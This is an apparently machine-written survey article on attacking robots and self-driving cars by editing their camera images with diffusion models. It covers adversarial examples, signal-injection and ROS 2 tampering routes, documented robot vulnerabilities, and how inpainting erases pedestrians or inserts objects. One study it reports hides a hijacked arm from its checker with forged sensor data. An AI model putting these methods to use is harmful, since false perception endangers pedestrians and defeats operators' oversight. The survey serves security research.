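# Diffusion-based scene editing as an attack on embodied agents

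## Robots, image editors and false camera images

An embodied agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, uses sensor data to act in the physical world. In diffusion-based scene editing, an attacker deceives the agent by altering its camera images with a diffusion model, a generative model that makes images by removing noise step by step. The attacker instructs the model to add something to the scene or remove something from it. The result looks like an ordinary photograph but misrepresents the real scene. An agent that relies on it may do the wrong thing even though none of its parts has malfunctioned.

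Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. An attacker alters the camera image before it reaches the driving software, erasing the pedestrian and filling the gap with asphalt and white stripes. The car's detector correctly finds no pedestrian in the edited image, so the car keeps its speed.

Research on misleading neural networks with altered images took off in 2013, but for years researchers mostly studied tiny numerical changes to images, made without changing the scene they show. Much of the vocabulary for attacks on robots comes from that work, as do many of the tests and defences.

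### The loop from camera to movement

An embodied agent runs in a loop. At each moment, its sensors deliver an observation, which includes camera images and may include distance measurements and the agent's own speed or joint angles. A policy, a rule that is usually a trained network, turns the observation into an action. The action changes the world, for example by moving a car two metres forward, and the next observation comes from the changed world.

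The policy receives only an observation of the world, not its true state. In the crosswalk case, the attacker changes the observation but not the state. The pedestrian keeps walking, and by the next frame the car that failed to brake is closer and has less room to correct. An agent's mistake therefore affects the situation it must act in next, whereas a photo classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture.

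In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works on robot control, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a sequence of upcoming actions Aₜ given the observation oₜ. The observation consists of camera images, a language instruction and the robot's physical state. Most of the models in the survey use only the current observation, because long histories take a lot of computation to process and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. A car that uses only the current observation has no record of a pedestrian who was visible half a second ago. Recent models for handling objects also tend to output several actions at once, so a single false frame can affect all of those actions before the model processes a new observation.

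### Kinds of agent

Much of the early work on attacking agents concerned policies trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Video games were the usual test bed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used policies that played Atari games. Each policy's input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output was one of the game's possible moves. Such a policy maps pixels to a move without producing an explicit description of the scene.

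A VLM planner works at a higher level. It is a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text together, that reads an instruction and an image and writes a plan for another component of the robot system to carry out. Kadam and Parsa cite PaLM-E as an early example. It had 562 billion parameters, took in sensor data alongside text, and served as a high-level planner. *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on such systems, describes general-purpose models like GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 as widely adopted for decisions in both driving and robot manipulation. A planner given a false image plans from a false premise. If the image wrongly shows no cup on the table, the plan will not mention a cup.

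Vision-language-action models do not depend on a written plan. Developers take a pretrained vision-language model and train it further to output movements directly: how far to shift the arm, how to rotate it, and whether to close the gripper. RT-2, the first of these models, expressed movements as text tokens, so the network could produce an arm motion in the same way as a word. Some designs also include a planner, which passes subtasks to the vision-language-action model.

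Both types of model have now been used to control the same simulated robot. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition where a simulated two-armed robot does chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. They trained one vision-language-action model for all 100 tasks, then used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for 14 of them. It looked around and moved the robot through software tools. On those 14 tasks, the general model averaged 0.639, on a scale where 1 means every goal condition was met, compared with 0.108 for the specialised model. The comparison is biased towards the general model because the team picked tasks on which it had already done better in trials. Still, it shows that a model not trained specifically for robot control can operate a robot in simulation, so research on false camera images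 has to consider both designs.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one every time. In one demonstration, the network labelled a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. A sizeable share of them also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different data.

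Their argument relied on the seemingly obvious premise that a small enough change cannot alter what a picture shows. On that premise, if the network's label changes, the network must be wrong, and nobody needs to check what the altered picture shows. This kind of change is called a pixel perturbation: a small numerical change to many pixels, chosen to mislead a model without changing the scene shown.

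*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual measures of how small a perturbation is, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum-change norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A robustness test sets a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under the chosen norm, and measures how often an attacker who stays within it can cause an error.

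Suppose the car's camera produces a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, and the test allows a maximum change of 0.03. One attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01. Another erases a pedestrian who covers 400 pixels, changing each of those pixels by 0.5, for example from the dark of a coat to the pale grey of the road.

| Change to the image | Maximum change | Euclidean size | Within the budget of 0.03? |
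| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 pixels by 0.01 | 0.01 | √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1 | Yes |
| 400 pixels by 0.5 | 0.5 | √(400 × 0.5²) = 10 | No |

The erasure leaves 96% of the image untouched but is still almost 17 times over the limit, so a test with this limit never includes it.

A shift of 0.01 per pixel can change a network's decision because many small effects add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose part of the network multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, the output grows by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the shift, m the average magnitude of a weight and n the number of pixels. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the output grows by 10, which is easily enough to change a decision. Random noise of the same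 size has much less effect because its shifts mostly cancel out. The more pixels an image has, the smaller each coordinated shift can be. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, using a shift no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

### What the attacker knows

To coordinate thousands of pixel changes, the attacker needs to know which direction to change each pixel, and the most direct way to find out is to inspect the network. This requires white-box access, which gives the attacker the model's structure, its weights and the gradients that show how each input number affects the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only what the model does in response to inputs. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to vision-language-action models. The black-box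 attacker observes the robot's actions or trajectories, which Yan and colleagues consider more realistic for a deployed system.

An attacker with only black-box access can still train a substitute model, compute a perturbation on it, and rely on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between networks. *ADVEDM* notes that many attacks on vision-language models assume an intermediate level of access, called grey-box. The attacker can access only the image and text encoder, which converts images and text into numbers for the rest of the model.

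Huang and colleagues extended adversarial attacks to agents in 2017 by perturbing the screen images given to trained policies in four Atari games. In many cases, a maximum change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered scores, but by less. With a real camera, a change of 0.001 would disappear in ordinary 8-bit encoding, so an attacker would have to add it after the image had been converted into the network's numerical input.

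In the game Pong, they also tried a limit on the sum of all the changes, which permits large changes to a few pixels. Although no one had set out to insert an object, the optimisation drew a second ball, lower on the screen than the real one, because this was the most damaging change for that policy under the limit.

### Leaving the budget behind

By 2018 several groups had become dissatisfied with the small-change rule. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty papers that defended against norm-bounded changes, often citing security as the reason. They could not find one compelling example of a real system whose attacker would have to keep the change undetectable. They also thought the norms measured the wrong thing, because hardly anyone would notice if a whole photograph shifted by one pixel, yet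 for most photographs that change is large under any of the usual norms.

Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is a stop sign. They observed that an attacker could knock the sign over instead of adding the subtle markings that researchers had worked hard to design to make a car misread it. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They proposed other rules for what an attacker may do, among them the "non-suspicious input", which can be anything a person would take for a real input.

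Similar experiments had begun that spring. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the colours of entire pictures, so that a frog might turn purple but was still clearly a frog. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, and a network hardened against pixel perturbations reached only 8.4%. Training on colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected such a network to stay vulnerable to other changes that preserve meaning. Because they required the meaning to stay the same, they set aside an earlier method whose natural-looking pictures might show a different kind of object from the original.

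In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) generated adversarial images from scratch rather than altering existing ones. They trained a generator to draw pictures of a requested class and searched its output for ones that a classifier got wrong. One classifier they attacked had a mathematical certificate that perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of handwritten digits. Human judges confirmed that 88.8% of the generated digits it misread showed the intended digit. This did not violate the certificate, which covered only small changes to real images and not images generated from scratch.

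The term "unrestricted adversarial example" spread quickly. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed an open contest. Defenders submit a model that tells birds from bicycles, and attackers may send it any picture, as long as human judges agree unanimously on what the picture shows. One danger the paper describes is a self-driving car whose vision system is confident that nobody is in front of it when somebody is. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) called norm-bounded examples "a small and rather artificial subset" of the inputs an attacker could use.

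*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) acknowledged that, without a norm, it is hard to compare the strength of two attacks and unclear how to define a provable defence. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial images, provided a rigorous definition of the term because earlier work had used it imprecisely.

In all of these attacks, as in 2013, an error is still a disagreement between the model and a person who looks at the same picture. Song and colleagues call an image x an unrestricted adversarial example when f(x) ≠ o(x), where f is the classifier and o is human judgement. The detector finds no pedestrian in the edited crosswalk frame, and neither would a person, so f(x) = o(x) and the frame does not qualify. It would not have won a prize in the bird-or-bicycle contest either. Gilmer and colleagues had allowed for this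 possibility, writing in effect that if an attacker can reach the goal without causing any labelling error, the whole game may be missing something important about the system's security. Both their fallen stop sign and the erased pedestrian are such cases, but only the edited frame misrepresents the scene, because the pedestrian is still there.

### Capable image editors

In 2018, erasing a pedestrian from a car's camera images would have been laborious. The generator that Song and colleagues used drew digits and small portraits of faces, and they had to train it separately for each dataset. It could not produce a convincing street scene with one person missing, so an attacker would have had to retouch the images by hand, which is far too slow for a moving car.

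*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes diffusion models as the state of the art in image synthesis. Its catalogue of fifty papers includes eighteen on attacks against image classifiers and ten on attacks against vision-language models. It groups the attacks by the diffusion model's role. In some, the attacker steers the generation with gradients from the target, much as in older white-box attacks. In others, the attacker uses an off-the-shelf model without gradients. The second kind matters most for scene editing, because an ordinary text-guided editor needs only a photograph and a sentence about what to change, and its user need not know anything about the network that will later process the result.

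Diffusion models can now produce altered driving scenes. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses a diffusion model to search for close variants of real driving images, with different shadows or road texture, that most degrade the map a car builds of its surroundings. The method changes only the road's appearance and keeps its layout fixed, on the grounds that an attacker cannot rebuild a road. An attacker who edits the camera image directly does not have that limit and can also change which objects appear on the road.

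## What counts as a factual scene edit and what access it requires

A factual scene edit changes an observation so that it plausibly depicts a false state of the world, for example by erasing a pedestrian. The definition concerns what the finished image shows, so an edit counts whether the attacker makes it with a diffusion model, ordinary photo-editing software or any other method.

Let s be the true state of the world and x the image that an untouched camera would deliver. The attacker replaces x with an image x′ that depicts a state s′. The replacement counts as a factual scene edit if it meets three conditions. The image must be false, meaning that s′ differs from s in some fact about the scene. It must be plausible, meaning that x′ could pass for an ordinary frame from that camera and s′ could really occur there. It must also preserve the rest of the scene, meaning that s′ matches s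 except for the altered fact and anything that depends on it, such as the shadow of a pedestrian who was added or removed.

| Condition | What it excludes | Example at the crosswalk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The image is false | Changes that leave the facts alone | Faint noise over the whole frame, with the pedestrian still visible |
| The image is plausible | Damage or nonsense that gives the change away | A black rectangle over the pedestrian |
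| The rest of the scene is preserved | Wholesale replacement | A frame from a different street that happens to be empty |

Human judgement determines what an image depicts. Someone who knows where the camera is but cannot see the street looks at x′ and lists what is there. The image is false if this list is wrong or omits something that should be in plain view. The model may well reach the same wrong conclusion about the street as this person, as it does at the crosswalk.

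Although often nobody is watching a robot's camera feed, edits need to be plausible because this helps in working out what caused a failure. Few models have trained on streets with black rectangles in them, so if a car fails to brake for a blacked-out pedestrian, the model may have been confused by the rectangle rather than affected by the missing person. A plausible edit makes that explanation much less likely.

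The requirement to preserve the rest of the scene rules out a picture of somewhere else, but not all old footage. A fixed corridor camera's frame from a minute before an intruder arrived can meet all three conditions. An old frame from a moving car fails because the parked cars and lane markings would be in the wrong places. The requirement has no sharp limit. Removing one pedestrian clearly preserves the rest of a street, but removing every vehicle from a motorway is harder to classify.

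### Hard cases

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute small pixel perturbations that disrupt driving models. In its leading example, the model mistakes a red light for green. A person looking at the perturbed frame still correctly sees red, so the frame is not a factual scene edit. Noise that hides a pedestrian from a detector but not from people is not one either.

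An attacker who recolours a traffic light in an image so that anyone would see it as green has made a factual scene edit. A perturbation that makes the model misread the light could cause the same crash, but the two attacks call for different remedies. A more robust model might read the perturbed image correctly, but it would not help with the recoloured light, because that image does show a green light.

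Some attacks use diffusion models but are not scene edits. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, a method in which the attacker prints a picture and leaves it in view of a robot arm's camera. To design the picture, the method adds noise to an ordinary image and has a diffusion model denoise it. Each step adjusts the result towards a picture that makes the robot perform an action the attacker chose. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the adjustment from the robot model's gradients. An attacker with black-box access instead tries slight variations of the picture and compares the actions they produce.

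In simulated tests on the vision-language-action model OpenVLA, the white-box patches succeeded every time. The black-box patches averaged 86.0% when Han and colleagues designed them on a model trained in simulation, and 79.3% when they used one trained on real robot data. The same measure was 23.5% with no patch in view and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the patch's place, so some of the damage comes from putting any unfamiliar picture in front of the robot. The patches also steered a real robot arm when printed.

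*DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model to search for natural-looking textures that cause a simulated robot arm to fail when applied to objects such as tablecloths. Of the tasks the robot completed with a plain coloured surface, it failed an average of 57.9% with the chosen textures and 19.7% with random natural textures. An anomaly detector flagged 45% of the chosen textures and at least 97.5% of older, more garish patches.

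In both attacks, the camera accurately records a real object, either a printed picture on the bench or a patterned cloth on the table. A person would describe the object correctly, but the robot's model responds badly to it.

The boundary is less clear if an attacker pastes the same tablecloth into the camera feed. This meets the definition because the image now shows a cloth that does not exist. But the false fact does not explain the robot's failure, since a robot should be able to pick up a cup from a patterned cloth. One way to separate the effect of the false fact from that of the pattern is to ask whether the agent's action would be sensible if the image were true. Driving on would be sensible if the crosswalk were empty, but failing to pick up a cup because of the pattern beneath it would not be sensible even if the cloth were real.

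Adversarial 3D objects are usually real or simulated objects with altered surfaces. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) recoloured single pieces of furniture in digital models of homes. They had white-box access to an agent that follows written directions, and they optimised the colours to make it stop early or take a different route. On one set of directions and routes not used in the optimisation, the agent stopped in 75% of cases, and it reached the attacker's chosen destination in 20%.

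In *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, Xie, He and colleagues (2025) attacked the component that names objects. In their opening example, the agent's model labels a chair a fire extinguisher. They optimised each object from many viewpoints because a navigating agent sees it from many angles. A person would still see a chair from every angle, so what the image shows is true and the attack is not a factual scene edit.

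Misleading text works in a similar way. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers on surfaces around a simulated home, bearing the name of the object that a household robot was meant to fetch. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of the 59 episodes, out of 1,199, in which they could attribute any failure to the stickers and not to the robot's own limitations. The robot saved the wrong label in its 3D map of the home, so the error persisted after the sticker left the camera's view, and the robot often delivered the wrong object.

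The robot's original detector does not respond to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, a model that matches images with text and is known to be susceptible to written words in images. Their result therefore applies to robots with a component like CLIP and is not a failure rate for household robots in general.

Changing the number on a real speed-limit sign in the camera image is a factual scene edit. The agent reads the altered number correctly and drives at a speed that would be legal if the sign actually showed it. A physical sticker is not a factual scene edit, because the image accurately shows what is there, even if the sticker's text is misleading.

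The definition of a factual scene edit depends on which facts matter. The map-construction attack described earlier varies shadows and road texture but leaves the road layout alone. Strictly speaking, a shadow's position is also a fact about the world, so a workable rule is to count only the facts that someone would mention when describing the scene for the agent's task. For a car mapping its lanes, this rule excludes a slightly longer tree shadow but includes a person-shaped shadow stretching out from behind a parked van, because that shadow implies that somebody is standing there.

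The simplest case is an ordinary object that someone physically puts in the room. If an attacker leaves a box in a corridor and a delivery robot turns back, the attacker may have achieved their goal, but the image is still true because the box is really there. The fallen stop sign that Gilmer and colleagues described is another example.

Conversely, a scene edit can be made without a diffusion model. Suppose a fixed camera looks down on a workbench and somebody puts a knife on it. The attacker can copy the bare patch of bench from an earlier frame and paste it over the knife. If the lighting has not changed, the result is false, plausible, and preserves everything else, so it counts as a factual scene edit. Copying is much harder with a moving camera. To erase a pedestrian, for example, the attacker has to fill in the road behind them, and no earlier frame is likely to show that road from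 exactly the right position. The attacker therefore needs a tool that can generate the missing part.

### Routes from the scene to the policy

The attacker in Iranmanesh and Liu's scenario needs only a printed sticker and brief access to the house. Delivering a false image usually requires more access. Yang and colleagues chose to attack furniture partly because changing an agent's pixels directly requires software access to the agent.

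A camera image reaches a policy in several stages. Light hits a sensor, which sends its readings over a cable to a computer. Software on the computer assembles the readings into an image and passes it to other programs, sometimes over a network. An attacker can interfere at any stage, but the access required and the quality of the false image vary widely.

An attacker can use a crude method that needs no software, holding a photograph of an empty corridor in front of the lens. A good enough photograph counts as a factual scene edit made by physical means, because the camera works normally but anyone watching the feed would describe the wrong scene. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) consider this trick in *GhostShot* and reject it because it could expose the attacker immediately. A flat photograph also does not change correctly as the robot moves.

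Ren and colleagues instead used radio interference, which works because the wiring inside a camera can act as an unintended antenna. They attacked CCD cameras, which use an older type of sensor that is still common in microscopy, surveillance and industrial inspection. A CCD sensor sends out its pixel readings one after another as an analogue signal. An attacker who varies the strength of a radio signal in step with that sequence can brighten or darken chosen pixels and so draw a shape in the picture.

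The interference affected all 15 commercial CCD cameras tested. In one experiment, it added cars and people to 60 dimly lit scenes. Three object detectors found the injected people every time and the injected cars in 96.67% to 100% of cases. On this type of sensor, interference can therefore add objects that detectors recognize, as well as spoil the image.

In these laboratory tests, the cameras faced a monitor in a shielded chamber with the antenna 7 cm away, and the effect weakened with distance. Ren and colleagues also tried to hide features in medical images by covering them with stripes, but a convincing removal would have to replace the missing object with believable background.

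Interference affects CMOS sensors, which are much more widely used, differently. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes noisy dots and coloured strips, which appear when rows of the image are lost on the way to the processor. The antenna was 5 to 20 cm from the camera. Ren and colleagues had not observed their drawing effect on any CMOS camera.

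*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) compares CCD and CMOS sensors. Its CCD example is a white car that was not in the scene, and its CMOS example is a traffic light that changes colour. The traffic light is the closest that CMOS interference comes to a factual scene edit, but attacks on CMOS sensors typically leave purple stripes across the image, which would make the frame implausible.

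A damaged image can still be dangerous. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues added simulated coloured strips to driving photographs. In clear weather, one model's score for detecting traffic objects fell from 0.755 to 0.250 (1 is perfect) when an image had 13 to 20 strips. They also cite 2023 work which found that an attacker could place a device as small as a credit card near a car's cameras and trigger it while the car was driving. But if a car misses a motorbike behind a coloured strip, it has received a corrupted image rather than a believable picture of an empty road.

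Software gives an attacker far more control over the picture. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest demonstration of a scene edit on a real robot. The researchers attacked a Franka robot arm that ran ROS 2, a widely used framework for passing messages, including camera frames, between a robot's programs. ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt messages, but malicious code on the computer connected to the arm altered them before that step, so ROS 2 protected and delivered the forgeries as if they were genuine.

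The attacker takes over the arm and hides this from whoever is checking its work, such as a human operator or another robot, by sending them data from a simulated arm that performs the assigned task properly. The attack succeeded with forged joint readings in all 200 trials, 100 with the security option on and 100 with it off.

Shen and colleagues then extended the attack to camera images. They gave an image-generating model a real frame of the starting scene and simulated views of the start and the finished task. They told it to keep the real background and make the simulated result look like a photograph. The output fits the definition because it shows the object in its target location regardless of where the real arm left it. The study includes example images from two cameras but does not measure how often they fool anyone. It describes the generator only as "VLM-based", so it is unclear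 whether a diffusion model was involved.

The forged picture is also a single image of the finished job. Shen and colleagues compare it to the photo a courier takes to prove a delivery, and they consider it impractical to forge several camera feeds in real time. A car's policy needs a steady supply of new frames, so deceiving it for more than a moment would require forging them in real time. A VLM planner that receives one image before writing its plan is an easier target.

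The experiment assumes that the malicious code is already on the computer. In Shen and colleagues' scenario, it arrives inside a third-party package that the robot's owner installs. They counted downloads of ready-made ROS packages to show that this is realistic. About 7.6 million of 74.7 million downloads, or 10%, came from outside the main verified publishers. They do not suggest that any of those packages is malicious. The count shows that robot owners often install software from little-known sources, and the attack depends on their doing so.

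If the security option is off, an attacker on the robot's network may not need to plant any code. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots controlled by language models, describes leaving it off as the common configuration in practice. The study considers one attacker who publishes false messages to a robot's ROS 2 channels and another who only puts text labels on objects in the robot's surroundings. If a robot accepts camera frames through an unprotected channel, the first attacker could in principle send it a false frame, while the second can only change what is physically in view.

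### Weaknesses in commercial robots

Researchers have documented serious security flaws in robots that are already on sale. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that this four-legged robot runs ROS 2 without authentication by default. Someone who plugs a wireless access point into one of its ports can join its network and monitor all of its data.

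INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a later advisory with the same title, describes further flaws that let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its live camera feeds, control its movements and manage sensors such as GPS and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. An attacker on the local network can also intercept and alter traffic between the robot and its operator. INCIBE listed no fix for either set of flaws.

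*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found that the Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, accepts a factory-default login from any device on the same local network. This gives an intruder full access to the robot's underlying computer. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, part of the Go2's messaging system also accepts program code from anyone on the network without checking who sent it.

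Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of Unitree's G1 humanoid that gives an attacker complete control of its computer. Still, they considered the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) also reports that certificate checks are disabled in Unitree's software, which could let an attacker alter control commands on their way to the robot.

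An intruder with complete control of a robot's computer could probably replace camera frames before they reach the policy, much as Shen and colleagues replaced them before they reached the checker. The reports on the Vision 60 and the Unitree robots show that attackers can get in, but none demonstrates frame replacement, so a working scene edit is still an inference.

Other flaws expose a camera stream without giving an attacker any evident way to alter it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robot security, cites a demonstration that SoftBank's Pepper robot sent its camera and audio streams unencrypted. DroneXL (2026) reported that a security researcher showed thousands of DJI's Romo robot vacuums still reporting in live after DJI said it had fixed the problem. Another flaw let users view their own vacuum's camera stream without the security code. The footage from such streams would still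 help an attacker prepare a convincing fake.

An older entry in the vulnerability database Vulners describes a flaw that gave an attacker something closer to the access a scene edit needs, a position between a robot's camera and the recipient of its video. The entry rates the impact on the video's availability as high and on its integrity as none. The rating therefore covers the risk that the operator loses the picture, but not the risk that the operator receives a false one.

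*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) notes that Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots its own cryptographic keys, whereas Unitree robots have had credential flaws that affected whole fleets. The survey rates protections for communication links as ready for field use and defences against manipulated perception as largely experimental.

The flaws above are all in robots. The driving studies give much less evidence that an attacker can access a car's camera data. Wang and colleagues list hacking into the images and attaching a device to the sensor as possible routes, but they demonstrated neither. Their tests with real vehicles used patches placed in the scene.

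An attacker who controls a robot's computer may have no reason to edit images. An intruder who exploits the 2026 flaws in the Vision 60, for example, can drive the robot directly. A false image is more useful to someone who wants to conceal what a robot is doing, as in Shen and colleagues' attack, or who can reach the camera but not the motors, such as an attacker using radio interference. If the robot records the edited images, its logs will show a sensible response to an ordinary scene, which could make the cause of an accident hard to trace.

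None of these studies or advisories reports a factual scene edit against a robot or car outside a research setting. INCIBE lists all six of its Vision 60 vulnerabilities as unexploited.

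## How diffusion models remove and add objects

An attacker who can replace a robot's camera frames still needs believable false ones. A diffusion model has learned to rebuild images from noise, so it can fill the gap left by erasing a pedestrian from a frame.

### From picture to noise and back

To train a diffusion model, developers take ordinary pictures and ruin them with noise in many small steps. Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, a study of attacks on agents that choose among images, write one step as

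xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · εₜ

Here x₀ is the clean picture, εₜ is fresh random noise with variance 1, and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise the step adds. Each step dims the picture slightly and lays a little noise over it. All the steps up to t combine into one jump:

xₜ = α · x₀ + σ · ε, with σ = √(1 − α²)

The number α is the product of the dimming factors so far. If β is 0.02 at every step, then after 50 steps α is about 0.6 and σ is about 0.8, so the noise is already stronger than the picture.

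A network called the denoiser receives the noisy picture xₜ and the step number t, and predicts the noise ε. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction ε̂ and the noise that the developers actually added. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σ · ε̂) / α

For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise is −1, the noisy value is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5. If the network predicts the noise to be −0.95, the estimate of the original value is (−0.5 + 0.76) / 0.6 ≈ 0.43, fairly close to 0.5.

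The estimate is much worse under heavy noise. Many different images could have produced the same noisy input, and a network trained on squared error predicts roughly their average, which is blurry. Diffusion models therefore usually remove only part of the predicted noise, run the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeat. The early passes set the layout, and the later ones add detail.

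Some newer models use a simpler formula. *StreamErase* (Dong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a system that removes objects from live video, mixes the clean picture x with noise z along a straight line, xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · z, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). Its network predicts the difference v = x − z. The principle is the same as before, since adding (1 − t) · v to xₜ gives back x.

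Most editors apply all this to a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, to save computation. An encoder network produces the latent, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. In one widely used design, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, stored as 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in total. Each cell covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The compression loses some detail, so the decoder redraws even the untouched parts slightly differently.

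### Text conditioning and guidance

The denoiser receives a written prompt as a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. At every position in the latent, it scores how relevant each vector is and takes in a mixture weighted by those scores. This operation, called cross-attention, lets the word "stripes" affect the road more than the sky.

Prompts followed in this way tend to have a weak effect, so most systems strengthen them with classifier-free guidance. During training, developers leave the prompt blank for some of the examples, and the network learns to denoise both with and without text. When making a picture, the system runs the network both ways at each step and combines the two predictions:

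ε̃ = ε̂(no prompt) + g · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

The guidance scale g sets how strongly the prompt affects the output. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 it has its ordinary effect, and values above 1 amplify that effect. If the model predicts 0.2 for a number without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Guidance can control shadows as well as the subject of a picture. *CrimEdit* (2025) describes a single model that removes, inserts and moves objects and has its own guidance scale. Raising that scale made the model draw larger shadows for the objects it inserted.

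### Erasing the pedestrian

Removal begins with a mask, which marks the part of the picture to replace. A person can draw the mask, or a segmentation network can outline an object such as a pedestrian automatically. The outline is rarely enough, because the object also affects the picture around it. *EffectLearner* (2026), a method for removing objects from video, looks for the object's shadow, its reflections in water, metal, glossy ground or windows, any light it emits or blocks, and physical traces such as ripples or dust. Removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk therefore means removing their shadow too, and their reflection if the road is wet.

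The editor encodes the frame and replaces the masked part of the latent with pure noise, so nothing of the pedestrian remains there. It then denoises step by step under a prompt that describes the wanted result, an empty crosswalk. After each step, it overwrites everything outside the mask with the original latent, noised to the same level:

zₜ ← m · zₜ(generated) + (1 − m) · zₜ(original)

The mask m is 1 inside the hole and 0 outside. At the end, the decoder produces pixels, and the editor copies only the filled area into the original frame, usually with a soft edge to hide the seam. This keeps the decoder's small errors out of the rest of the frame. Other inpainting models skip the overwriting step. StreamErase, for example, feeds its network the original video and the mask alongside the noise.

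The network predicts the noise for the whole latent together, so the surroundings limit what can appear in the hole. If a white stripe enters the hole on the left and comes out on the right, a prediction that continues the stripe has a lower expected error than one that breaks it, because such stripes are continuous in nearly all the street pictures used for training. The same applies to asphalt grain and kerb lines.

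The fill is still a guess. If a child is standing behind the pedestrian, hidden from the camera, the edited frame will probably show empty road there too.

Diffusion models get light and shadow right for a similar reason, provided the training data contain examples of them. Dong and colleagues trained a model on 16,000 pairs of videos, each showing the same scene with and without an object. Where the two videos differ by more than a set amount, the object must have affected the picture, either directly or through its shadow. An extra term in the training loss makes the network attend to those places.

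A strict mask can defeat this training because the blending step restores any part of the pedestrian's shadow that falls outside the mask, whatever the network predicted. Removers that handle shadows must therefore be able to change some of the picture outside the mask they receive. *OSOR* (2026) predicts a suitable region from an imperfect mask. *GeoRemover* (2025) removes the object from a representation of the scene's geometry, then renders the picture from the remaining geometry, so no object is left to cast a shadow.

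### Adding a box to a corridor

Adding an object requires more choices than removing one. Suppose an attacker wants a delivery robot to turn back and adds a cardboard box to its view of an empty corridor. The box needs a position, a size and an angle, and the empty floor does little to determine them.

Diffusion models can help choose where to add an object, since their training pictures show where things usually stand. *HiddenObjects* (2026) extracted likely positions from such models and inserted objects there. An automatic judge scored the results above those from earlier placement models. However, its scores are only a rough guide, because it gave random positions higher scores than some human-chosen ones, possibly because its scoring favoured large regions. *PhysInsert* (2026) lets the user give the position in words or as a rectangle.

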